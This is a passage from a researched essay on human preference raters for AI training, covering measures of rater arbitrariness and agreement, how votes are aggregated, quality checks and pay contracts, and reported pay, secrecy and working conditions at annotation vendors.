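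In the medication task, whether a rater's choice is legitimate depends heavily on the list of principles. Suppose the list includes "refer to experts" and "reduce patient anxiety", which Buyl and colleagues use in their own medical example. A rater who prefers the warm reply has then made a legitimate choice between the two. If someone deletes the second principle, the same choice becomes arbitrary in Buyl and colleagues' sense, because it goes against every principle that favours either answer.

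They measure arbitrariness as the share of such clear cases in which the rater chose the other answer. For conflicts, they count how often the rater sided with each principle. They then calculate a weight for each principle, using the same kind of formula that turns raters' choices into reward-model scores. To compare two judges, human or machine, they rank the principles by each judge's weights and calculate the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order.

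They applied these measures to two public safety datasets, one from Anthropic's 2022 project and one from Peking University. The list had 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favoured. Principles conflicted in about 15 to 20% of the pairs of answers. In the rest, the principles either agreed or favoured neither answer.

In the clear cases, Anthropic's raters chose the other answer 28.9% of the time. For the Peking data, the figure was 14.0% when raters judged safety, 14.4% when they gave a general preference and 20.0% when they judged helpfulness. When principles conflicted in the Anthropic data, no principle won every time, but the raters gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech came near the bottom, which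 is unsurprising in data about avoiding harm.

The 28.9% is not an error rate. Anthropic had not given its workers this list, which comes from a later project, so they broke no rule by departing from it. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether an answer is cruel also takes judgment, and in their study GPT-4o made that judgment. When they tested GPT-4o as a rater, it went against the agreed principles less than 1% of the time, largely because it was agreeing with itself. In the influence-function study, human judges called only 13 of 100 random comparisons from Anthropic's data mislabelled. The two studies used different samples, but another person would probably find many of the "arbitrary" choices reasonable.

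Raters' priorities may also get lost in training. Buyl and colleagues trained reward models on the Anthropic data, and these models put 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human raters. After training with reward models, two language models differed from the raters on 71% and 44% of pairs. Two random orderings would differ on about half. The first model had been almost as far off before this training, at 69%, and had gone against the agreed principles in about two-thirds of clear cases. The researchers tested it by having it compare two answers, and it may have been bad at that, so the result is weaker evidence of what it would write. Still, a developer that defers to its raters' priorities cannot assume the finished model will follow them.

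More rules would not remove the need for discretion. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles settles some cases but would probably create new conflicts, while removing controversial ones leaves more cases without guidance. They compare current practice to a kangaroo court in which annotators have "unchecked power". But the power seems to lie with the company that instructs the annotators. Anthropic's workers had latitude because the company gave it to them, and the company could have withdrawn much of that latitude with a few pages of definitions.

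### Who sets the standard

For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two annotation firms, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and carried out 24 interviews with annotators, managers and computer-vision specialists. They found that clients' interests profoundly influenced the labels, whereas previous research had largely blamed biased labels on annotators' personal views. A client first turned its needs into instructions, and the categories then came down through the firm's hierarchy to the annotators.

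People at these firms often treated the categories as a technical matter. Miceli and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a meaning that others come to accept as natural. An annotator could decide which category suited an image, but the client had already chosen the categories. Blaming the annotator for a biased dataset would overlook the client's choice.

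The choice of firms may have made this pattern easier to find. Miceli and colleagues picked companies with traditional hierarchies, and they expected tensions over power to be more visible among workers from poor and vulnerable groups. Labelling images also usually leaves less room for opinion than deciding whether a chatbot was helpful. For chatbots, the best recent evidence comes from instructions reporters have obtained.

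*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes guides for hundreds of contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. The contractors read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several possible responses. According to one guide, the style should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The contractors also train the model to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human. OpenAI made those decisions, so this part of the work is extension. But a rater in the medication task still has to decide how much warmth is appropriate. OpenAI's reply to Cox was about privacy. The company said it filters out personal information before contractors see a conversation, but acknowledged that some can get through.

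Vendors may describe the raters' role differently. A spokesperson for Mercor, which supplies contractors for ChatGPT work, told Cox that the company hires experts for "their expertise and judgement", which describes the evidence role. Both descriptions can be accurate if OpenAI sets the tone and an expert judges the facts, but a single overall rating would then mix OpenAI's standards with the expert's.

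Instructions on politics show the developer's influence most clearly. According to CBS News, a Business Insider investigation found that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told its "AI tutors" to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Onboarding documents said that its chatbot, Grok, should not impose an opinion that confirmed or denied a user's bias, but should also avoid claiming that both sides of a debate had merit when they did not. The tutors had to decide when that was the case, and they already knew what the company disliked. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds that reviewers were told to challenge answers on feminism and socialism.

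Musk has described xAI's aim as "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not". This suggests that its tutors supply evidence about facts, but their reported instructions look more like extension. Coyne calls such a mismatch between public description and actual practice misattribution. It would become laundering if xAI presented the resulting slant as its tutors' independent finding. Coyne thinks it would be more responsible for developers to seek binding public input on politically controversial questions.

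Raters may also be told to judge answers outside their expertise. GlobalLogic, a firm that evaluates answers from Google's Gemini chatbot, used to tell raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". In December 2024, Android Authority relayed a TechCrunch report that raters were now told to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". A physician's rating of an answer about drug dosage is evidence of whether the dosage is right. A layperson's rating can show whether the answer is clear, but a developer would be at fault for relying on it to check accuracy.

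Instructions can also leave out a judgment that raters can make. Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026), which summarises another 404 Media investigation, describes contractors who see a user's photo, the user's request and two edits by Microsoft's Copilot. They choose the better edit based on whether it follows the request, leaves the rest of the image alone, avoids visible flaws and has good overall quality. Some requests asked Copilot to shorten a woman's skirt or enlarge her breasts, and one contractor called many of the sexual prompts "dubiously consensual".

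None of the reported criteria concerns the consent of the person in the photo. If both edits carried out such a request, a contractor who followed the criteria would have to favor the better edit, whatever she thought of the request. Contractors discussed the disturbing prompts on an internal message board, but their choice between two edits would not record an objection to making either. Microsoft replied that it uses customer data as its terms of use describe, including to improve products and enforce its code of conduct.

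## Disagreement among raters and the checks on their work

A second rater given the medication task, with the same instructions and few minutes to decide, may well choose B. The company then has to decide whether one of the two raters made a mistake, and which one. That decision affects whose judgment is used to train the model, and sometimes who keeps the work.

### How often raters agree

Agreement in the early projects was modest. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that labellers in OpenAI's 2020 experiments with summaries agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons. The researchers who had set the task agreed with each other on 73%, but on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons. Their agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the contractors who trained InstructGPT. At Anthropic,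 Bai and colleagues checked their crowdworkers' choices afterwards and found that they matched the researchers' own about 63% of the time, which they called poor.

Disagreeing with a researcher's answers a quarter of the time does not show that a rater is careless, because researchers disagree with one another about as often.

Raw percentages also make agreement look better than it is, because two people tossing coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

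kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters label the same 100 replies.

| | Rater 2: harmful | Rater 2: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: harmful | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Rater 1: harmless | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 replies, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each calls 30% of the replies harmful. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have said "harmful" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and "harmless" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, which makes chance agreement 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which puts their agreement roughly halfway between chance and perfect. By the same reasoning, if raters are equally likely to pick either reply in a pair, InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 and Anthropic's 63% to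 about 0.26.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly every item has the same answer. *SameFact* (2026), a study of how AI systems respond to safety facts, had two people check 120 pairs of test scenarios. They agreed on whether the proposed action made sense in context for all but one pair. If both passed the other 119, their agreement rate of 119 in 120 equals the rate expected by chance, so kappa is zero, and a vendor that removed raters for low kappa would remove them both.

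Agreement among raters is not clearly better in newer datasets. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes in two public collections, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people had judged each pair of replies. Raters preferred opposite replies in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs where everyone's preference was slight. A version of kappa that counts strong disagreements more heavily was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed how well AI assistants supported their users' ability to decide for themselves. Despite attention checks, agreement between each worker and the average of the others was only 0.32 on a similar scale.

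### Four causes of the same split

Two raters can disagree because one did not read the replies, because one had no settled view, because they understood the question differently, or because they want different things from a chatbot. Only the first is plainly a failure of effort, but all four look the same in the data.

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the causes of disagreement by reading samples of the pairs of replies that had split raters. Differences over length contributed to about 40% of these splits, and differences over format to 20 to 32%. In about a fifth, the user's request had more than one sensible reading. For example, when a user asked the model to pretend to be a database server, one reply described itself as a server in the first person, and the other acted like one and waited for a command. Factual errors and broken replies contributed to 14% of splits in MultiPref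 and 24% in HelpSteer2. Sorting the splits took judgment, and when three of the researchers classified the same new examples, their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6.

Ambiguity also shows up when researchers use AI models as extra raters. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models labelled texts that people had coded for earlier studies. In the studies with more reliable coding, the models matched a held-out human coder about 89% of the time on texts the other coders agreed on and 66% of the time on texts they disagreed on. The models also disagreed more among themselves on the texts that the coders disagreed on. Since models don't get bored or skip paragraphs to finish early, this suggests that much of the disagreement came from the texts or the coding instructions.

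Ratings sometimes conflict because the company changes its instructions. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor who followed both sets of instructions perfectly could rank the same two replies in opposite orders.

Differences of value are harder to isolate, because researchers need many people to judge the same items and need to know something about the raters. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes over 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations with a chatbot. In the part that *GRASP* (2023) analyses, 104 people from balanced age and ethnic groups each rated all 350 conversations. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) reports that demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement in DICES, and that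 clinical experts also disagree, though for other reasons. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links the ratings of 1,500 people from many countries to their profiles. Its designers chose value-laden topics and gave no guidelines on what a good reply was, so raters who disagreed were not breaking any rule.

A rater's personal traits are a weak predictor of any particular rating. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people score 150 requests to an AI for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher scores on average, and raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. But raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. The content of the request explained 27%. The researchers deliberately chose requests ranging from harmless to plainly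 harmful, which leaves less of the variation for personal traits to explain.

In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked raters to explain their judgments of whether AI-generated images were biased, sexually explicit or violent, and collected 5,372 comments from 637 people. Many comments gave reasons that the form had no category for. One rater wrote of a picture, "Scary without knowing it is paint. Most would assume blood." Others found distorted faces disturbing, or objected that the image did not match the request. A reviewer who saw only the labels might have marked these raters as wrong. A third of the raters left no comments, however, so the comments are not a fair sample of all the raters' reasons.

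In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowdworkers to judge the fairness of short texts and explain which parts of their background had influenced their judgments, then interviewed five of them. The workers slowed down, admitted uncertainty and sometimes changed their minds. They spent an average of 32 minutes on two rounds of labelling, far longer than most annotators get.

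Raters' explanations are also imperfect evidence. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) points out that people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision, and they may come up with a reason afterwards. The paper instead infers the rule a rater seems to be following from the pattern of her labels. If several raters follow the same unexpected rule, the instructions are probably unclear.

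### Raters who disagree with themselves

Someone with a settled opinion should give roughly the same answer when asked the same question twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this idea and sixty years of survey research to argue that RLHF may not measure genuine preferences. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several issues, people's answers to the same question, months apart, were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later found that people also form opinions on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so describing the same odds as "90% survival" or "10% mortality" leads to different choices.

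Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM and PluriHarms for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and found that 35.7% of the pairs in PluriHarms and 19.9% in PRISM were inconsistent. The PRISM figure overstates raters' instability because only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies, and a rater may reasonably score different replies differently.

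The researchers then examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the message, the reply and the model were all the same. They classed 25 as ratings with no opinion behind them. For example, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed another 14 as opinions constructed on the spot. In one of these, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, such as a 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's words. The researchers judged the remaining case to be a real but unsettled view.

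PluriHarms examined the effect of wording using only three pairs of requests, which one researcher had judged to be equivalent. On these pairs, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a near-equivalent in different technical language.

The best-known result concerns what happens to group verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

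inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of her scores

The ratio compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme with how much they vary across unrelated requests. It is near 1 when the scores vary equally in both cases, and well below 1 when the rater treats the theme consistently. The researchers divided the raters at the median ratio. To imitate a small project, they repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority vote on whether its harm score was above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of requests and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100.

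The appendix supports a smaller effect. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and for 11 prompts when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% appears to combine the two counts. The 13-point figure (13.19) is the gap between the two halves, and the more consistent raters were stricter. Because the halves are the same size, removing one would move the overall average by about half as much.

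The ratio is also a flawed measure of consistency because PluriHarms mixes mild and severe requests on similar subjects. A rater who gives 20 to a mild question about self-harm and 90 to a severe one has more variance within that theme than a rater who gives both 90, yet she may have read more carefully. Some of the raters classed as inconsistent may have been making finer distinctions, which could also partly explain why they seemed more lenient.

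Even with those reservations, the study makes it harder to blame unreliable data on a few bad workers. Raters' inconsistency varied along a continuum, with no separate group of highly inconsistent raters, and their age, politics, education and other traits hardly predicted it. Raters had to give a number each time, including the one who scored a greeting at 10 and then at 100.

### A verdict that most raters reject

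Even if every rater reads carefully and has a firm opinion, their combined verdict can be one that most of them reject. Suppose three raters judge one reply under a rule that a reply passes if it is both accurate and harmless.

| | Accurate? | Harmless? | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

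If the developer counts votes on each criterion, the reply passes, because two of the three raters judge it accurate and two judge it harmless. If the developer instead asks each rater for an overall verdict, the reply fails by two to one, because only one rater judges it both accurate and harmless. The results differ even though no rater has reasoned incorrectly or changed her mind.

Legal scholars were the first to notice this problem, now known as the doctrinal paradox. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) credits Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager with presenting it in 1986. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) describes a 2002 proof by Christian List and Philip Pettit that no procedure satisfying certain natural-looking conditions can always avoid such contradictions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) applies the paradox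 to chatbots. In its example, a majority finds an output safe and a majority finds it helpful, but a majority also thinks the model should not give it.

Rater 1 agrees with the pass, but her vote counted no more than the others'. Raters 2 and 3 answered honestly, and each would have rejected the reply. The developer's decision to count by criterion settled the result, though the developer may not have noticed that there was a decision to make. A developer makes the same decision by using a rubric that awards points for separate criteria.

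Counting by criterion can be a good choice. If accuracy is a matter of fact and Rater 3 is wrong about it, this method corrects her mistake, whereas an overall vote lets it cause a sound reply to fail. But the raters are then, in Coyne's terms, supplying evidence from which the developer draws its own verdict, so the developer would be misdescribing the pass if it called it "what our raters decided".

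Combining raters' preferences can also produce a cycle. If three raters rank three replies from best to worst as ABC, CAB, and BCA, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model cannot represent this cycle because it gives each reply a single score. Trained on these votes alone, it would score all three replies equally, even though each pair has a majority favorite. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern and Micha, 2026) describes standard methods as compressing people's preferences into one score that is meant to apply universally.

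In practice, dissent often disappears earlier. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out items with high disagreement, so people who trained on it never saw some raters' honest work. Zhang and colleagues put the votes back and tested what reward models learned. One model, trained on combined scores from one to five, predicted a gap of 1.57 points between two replies when the raters had agreed. It still predicted a gap of 1.34 when some raters had strongly preferred one reply and others had strongly preferred the other, so its scores barely showed that the raters had been divided. The researchers propose a reward model that predicts a spread of scores, which was better at recognising pairs that divided raters.

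### Screening, gold labels and reviewers

Companies check raters before and during the work. To screen raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI had candidates flag sensitive text, rank replies, answer delicate requests, and say which groups' sensitivities they felt able to recognise. Its researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and aimed for about 75% agreement, but did not apply the cut-off rigidly. Researchers on the earlier summary task agreed with one another 73% of the time, so some of them might have failed such a test. Screening also did not clearly make raters agree more with each other. A second group of contractors, whom OpenAI hired without the test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for those who had passed.

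Once work begins, a vendor can slip in items with gold labels, which are answers that it or the developer has set in advance. A rater who misses too many may be warned, retrained or removed from the project. This works well if the question has a definite right answer. A gold label favouring Reply B would be a good one, because a rater who dislikes preachy replies might learn from it that stopping an antidepressant suddenly is dangerous.

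If both replies give the warning, one warmly and one curtly, and the vendor's gold label is the curt one, a rater who prefers the warm reply has missed nothing. The software still records the same failure as if she had overlooked the warning. If she wants to keep working, she will learn to predict the vendor's taste, and her ratings will then match what the developer already believed. That may be what a developer wants from annotators who stand in for its own staff, but it ruins the data if the purpose was to find out what people like.

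An honest rater can also fail a check through bad luck. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several ways of labelling against a set that people had already verified, and people working without AI tools matched it at most 81% of the time. The paper acknowledges that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined". If a careful rater has a 0.8 probability of matching the gold label on each item, and the vendor requires eight out of ten, she will fail about one test in three.

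Reviewers can at least read the item and ask what the rater was thinking, which can expose a fault in the task. *BeaverTails* (2023) gives an example from a safety dataset labelled by 70 full-time crowdworkers. Inspectors sampled each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. At first the researchers and workers disagreed about whether a factually wrong answer could count as harmless and how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. The researchers concluded that their own criteria were too simple. After they changed the approach, agreement rose by about 15%, and over two months it went from 60–70% to around 90%.

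Better criteria and practice probably each account for some of that rise. But the workers also knew which answers got a batch accepted, and a rising agreement rate can't show whether people have understood the standard or have given up arguing with it.

Time limits are a cruder check. They stop raters from billing an hour for a minute's work, but they also penalise a rater who takes time to look up whether a drug is safe to stop taking. If the limit is too short to read both replies properly, the company is responsible for the hurried reading that results.

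### Repeat items and pay for effort

A company can check a rater's consistency by showing her the same item twice, without having to decide which answer is right. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with checking her answers against an expert's. In the paper's model, a rater treats each item carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. When she is careful, her choice is like a draw from the population's preferences.

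Under the model, if 70% of people prefer Reply A in a pair, a perfectly careful rater and a perfectly careful expert each pick A with probability 0.7, so they agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A rater who tosses a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time. Telling the two raters apart with a 5% error rate would take roughly 400 such items. If a careful rater repeats her own choice 95% of the time and the coin-tosser does so 50% of the time, about ten repeated items are enough.

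Real datasets also contain easier pairs, but on three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal expert would have needed 100 to 500 items to assess one rater reliably. They remark that a company that can pay experts for that much checking could hire them to do the labelling instead.

Repeat items are also fair to dissenters, because a rater who disagrees with everyone else passes as long as she agrees with herself. But they don't catch a rater who always picks the longer reply, because her answers are consistent even if she hasn't read either reply. The method also depends on careful people rarely changing their answers, and the work of Ghafouri and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this for questions of value. A rater who thinks harder the second time and changes her mind, as some of Arzberger and colleagues' participants did, would look careless.

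Liu and colleagues then ask how to turn the results into pay. The developer wants careful work but cannot see effort, and the rater bears the cost of making it. They compare two contracts:

- **Bonus:** the rater gets a base wage, plus a fixed sum if enough of her repeated answers match.
- **Linear pay:** her pay rises steadily with the share that match.

Liu and colleagues measure how far each contract falls short of the ideal result, which the developer would get if it could observe effort directly. With n repeated items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under linear pay. Going from 100 repeated items to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter under linear pay, but only to a little under half under the bonus. A bonus gives a rater a strong reason to take more care only when she is close to the pass mark, while linear pay rewards extra care at any level.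 Liu and colleagues prove that no other kind of contract shrinks the shortfall faster than linear pay does.

These theorems assume a worker who weighs money against effort. They don't account for a worker who is tired, or who finds a way to be consistent without being careful. They do imply that whoever writes the contract is partly responsible for quality, because a company that pays the same for random answers as for careful reading should expect some raters to answer at random.

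### Careless and dishonest work

Some raters cheat. The contractor who chose answers at random is one example, and Cox reported on others who lost their jobs training OpenAI's models because they used AI to do the work. In 2023 three researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a text classifier that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The rate could be quite different when the task is comparing two replies rather than writing.

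In 2025 the business magazine *Inc.* reported that, according to internal documents from the vendor Scale AI, contractors had filled a project for Google with spam, including gibberish and chatbot-written text. Scale disputed the story.

Agreement checks may not catch raters who secretly submit a model's answers, and could reward them. In *HumanAgencyBench*, OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the average human score at 0.583, while the typical crowdworker agreed with the average of the others at 0.32. *HumanAgencyBench* presents this as support for using models as judges. But a worker who pasted in o3's answers would also have looked more reliable than most of those who did their own work. The developer would be paying for human judgment and receiving the output of another company's model, or of its own.

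People can also corrupt feedback deliberately to push a model in a direction they favour, a threat that researchers have begun to study.

### The rater's fault or the task's

A rater is at fault when she could tell what the task required, had the time and knowledge to do it, and did something else. For example, she might choose at random between two readable replies, pass off a chatbot's text as her own against the rules, or falsely claim to be a pharmacist to get better-paid work. Guessing when the instructions allow her to skip is a less serious fault. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and encouraged them to rank replies of similar quality as ties.

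When a project doesn't let raters skip an item or record a tie, the designer is mostly responsible for the answers they make up. The designer is also mostly responsible when raters fail to match a gold label on a matter of taste, or miss errors that nobody asked them to look for. For example, Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. The researchers had told them to reward honest answers but had not expected them to do much fact-checking. It would be unfair to call those workers careless for not clicking on the links, although the model still learned from their choices.

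Responsibility for mistakes caused by fatigue is harder to assign. Liu and colleagues list exhaustion and lack of expertise among the ordinary causes of poor ratings by people with no bad intentions. A rater who works a fourteenth hour to earn more is partly responsible for any resulting errors, and so is a company that pays too little for raters to get by on fewer hours.

A single click seldom shows whether a rater was careless or honestly disagreed, but a pattern of answers across obvious and divisive cases can. Someone who picks at random will do as badly on the obvious cases as on the divisive ones, while an honest dissenter will get the obvious cases right and differ from other raters on the rest. A company that wanted to punish only carelessness would therefore test raters on cases that almost everyone judges alike, and leave divisive cases out of decisions about pay or removal.

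The answers that the annotator who clicked on A gave to other pairs, in which one reply was plainly dangerous, would help show whether she was at fault. If she had clear instructions and enough time but chose the dangerous reply in many of those pairs too, she is at least partly at fault. If she got them right, she more likely chose A because she didn't know enough about antidepressants, and the vendor had assigned her the task without asking what she knew about them.

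## Contracts, pay and secrecy: what raters know and can refuse

The annotator in the medication task could have skipped the pair or told a manager that she knew nothing about antidepressants. Whether she could realistically have done either depended on her contract, how the vendor assigned work, and how badly she needed the money. These conditions also largely determined how much control and knowledge she had, and so how much anyone can blame her.

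Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 in depth. For *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, the journalist Josh Dzieza (2026) spoke to more than 30 raters, most of whom asked for pseudonyms. That feature is the original source of Katya's story. Neither sample is random. The union wants to organise these workers, and people with a grievance are probably more willing to talk to a reporter, so both investigations are better evidence that a practice exists than of how common it is.

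### Whose model, and for what

Katya's managers were following normal practice when they spoke only of "the client". According to Dzieza, projects have codenames, and a rater who works out who the customer is is not allowed to tell anyone, even colleagues. Under one Mercor agreement, raters can describe their work only in phrases such as "providing expertise in XYZ domain to improve models for a top AI lab". Some raters are so afraid of breaking the rules that they replace even the codenames in public forums, for example by calling a project named Raven "Poe".

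The purpose of the work can be just as unclear. A former online tutor named Ernest marked, to the millisecond, when people in short recordings started and stopped speaking. Many of the clips had someone saying "huh" or "I see" to a chatbot, so he assumed, but did not know, that he was helping a model converse more naturally.

Some raters do find out which company they are working for. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, one reporter speaks openly of having worked for Meta, and about 5,000 people on one Mercor project tagged Instagram videos for the same company. Vendors may also know less than raters suppose. A senior employee of a large vendor told Dzieza that developers don't tell vendors what they will buy, "so we inevitably keep the contributors in the dark".

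Developers have an ordinary commercial reason for secrecy. They often order data in areas where a model is weak, so a competitor who learned that a company was suddenly hiring chemists could guess what was wrong with its model. Matthew McMullen, an executive with about a decade in the industry, told Dzieza that secrecy also stops raters from using their experience to ask for more money, because they cannot prove what they have done. He called this silence the labs' "pricing power".

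A rater's blame depends more on how her work is used than on who the client is. An annotator judging conversations with people who are practising their English might reasonably reward encouragement. If the developer also uses her ratings to train a model that answers questions about medicines, she has contributed to something she could hardly have foreseen. The client's name matters more to a rater who objects to certain customers. Scale AI, which runs the rating platform Outlier, also works for the US Department of War. In May 2026 the ceiling on its agreement with the department rose from $100 million to $500 million, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*. Outlier's raters may have no part in that work, but a rater could not confirm that from a codename.

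### Skipping a task or questioning it

Written rules on skipping vary. OpenAI let its InstructGPT contractors skip very unclear prompts, while GlobalLogic told its raters not to skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge. Even where the rules allow it, skipping can cost raters pay. On Katya's second project, managers announced new tasks about half an hour ahead, and everyone "would drop what they were doing and jump on them like piranhas" while a bar on the screen showed how many were left. A rater who stopped to consider whether she was qualified would have lost tasks to others.

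After that she might wait without pay. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received any pay for time when no tasks were available.

The survey also found that 87% of respondents regularly received tasks they lacked adequate training for. Among those who had an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. A rater who knows she lacks the training for a task cannot escape blame by saying she thought she was competent, but if the vendor keeps sending her such tasks, she has a better claim that the choice was not hers.

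Asking for guidance did not always help. Chris, a television producer who rated for Mercor, complained that a manager might answer a clear, polite question with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment." Other professionals described contradictory instructions from managers in their twenties. When Mercor moved thousands of people to a project called Nova, it deleted the help and support channels and cut off direct messages between workers. An email to the support desk went to everyone on the project, and soon about a thousand of them were replying to one another.

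Raters who joined Mercor during its first recruiting drive told Dzieza that the company had treated them well at first and that they could take questions to human supervisors, which is uncommon on such platforms. People who have managed data vendors said that new companies often attract raters with good treatment, but conditions get worse as the companies compete for large contracts.

### What it costs to say no

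Respondents to the union's survey earned a median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Turning down even one evening's work is a significant loss for someone in that position.

Some raters earn far more. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports that platforms are recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or more. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, puts Surge AI's top rate at $1,000 an hour, for startup chief executives and venture capitalists. A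 rater earning $150 an hour would match the survey's annual figure in about 151 hours.

Even well-paid raters may find it hard to refuse a task, because the work may stop at any time. Chris, who had written a science-fiction screenplay for an AI company, had no income besides rating. A radiologist with a hospital job can more easily turn down a task. Raters' freedom to refuse or speak up probably depends more on having other income than on hourly pay, so a vendor that recruits experts who have recently lost their jobs should not assume they will speak up as freely as those who still have jobs.

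Raters seldom know what will get them removed. People on Surge AI's platform, Data Annotation Tech, log in to find no tasks so often that they call it "the dash of death". One man with a master's degree in divinity, who was teaching voice models to respond with suitable feeling, found one morning that his dashboard was empty and the support button didn't work. He wondered whether he had worked too much or the quality of his work had dropped, but nobody told him. Raters who don't know why others were removed may think any refusal is risky, even one the vendor would have accepted.

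The hardest case comes from a lawsuit against Mercor. According to the complaint, a man learned only after accepting a project that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts, and he risked deactivation if he abandoned it. The court has yet to test his account, but the same difficulty would arise on any project that hides its content until people have signed up.

Many people pretend to meet an unreasonable demand instead of refusing it. Chris turned off the time-tracking software while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid when he went over the target. A retail expert's target for writing a prompt that would defeat a model was cut from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She also turned off the tracker, and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompt so that they could not answer it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the prompt sounded AI-generated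 and, if so, to make it sound more human. That broke the rules and was her own decision. But unpaid hours like Chris's make a target look achievable in the vendor's records, and may encourage the vendor to shorten it again.

Raters do sometimes refuse work. Nova paid $16 an hour, which was below the minimum wage in California and some other states, while Mercor had previously been paying $21 for the same work. Thousands joined anyway, but Katya decided the money was not worth it and applied to a coffee shop. Before she could leave rating, another of her projects started up again.

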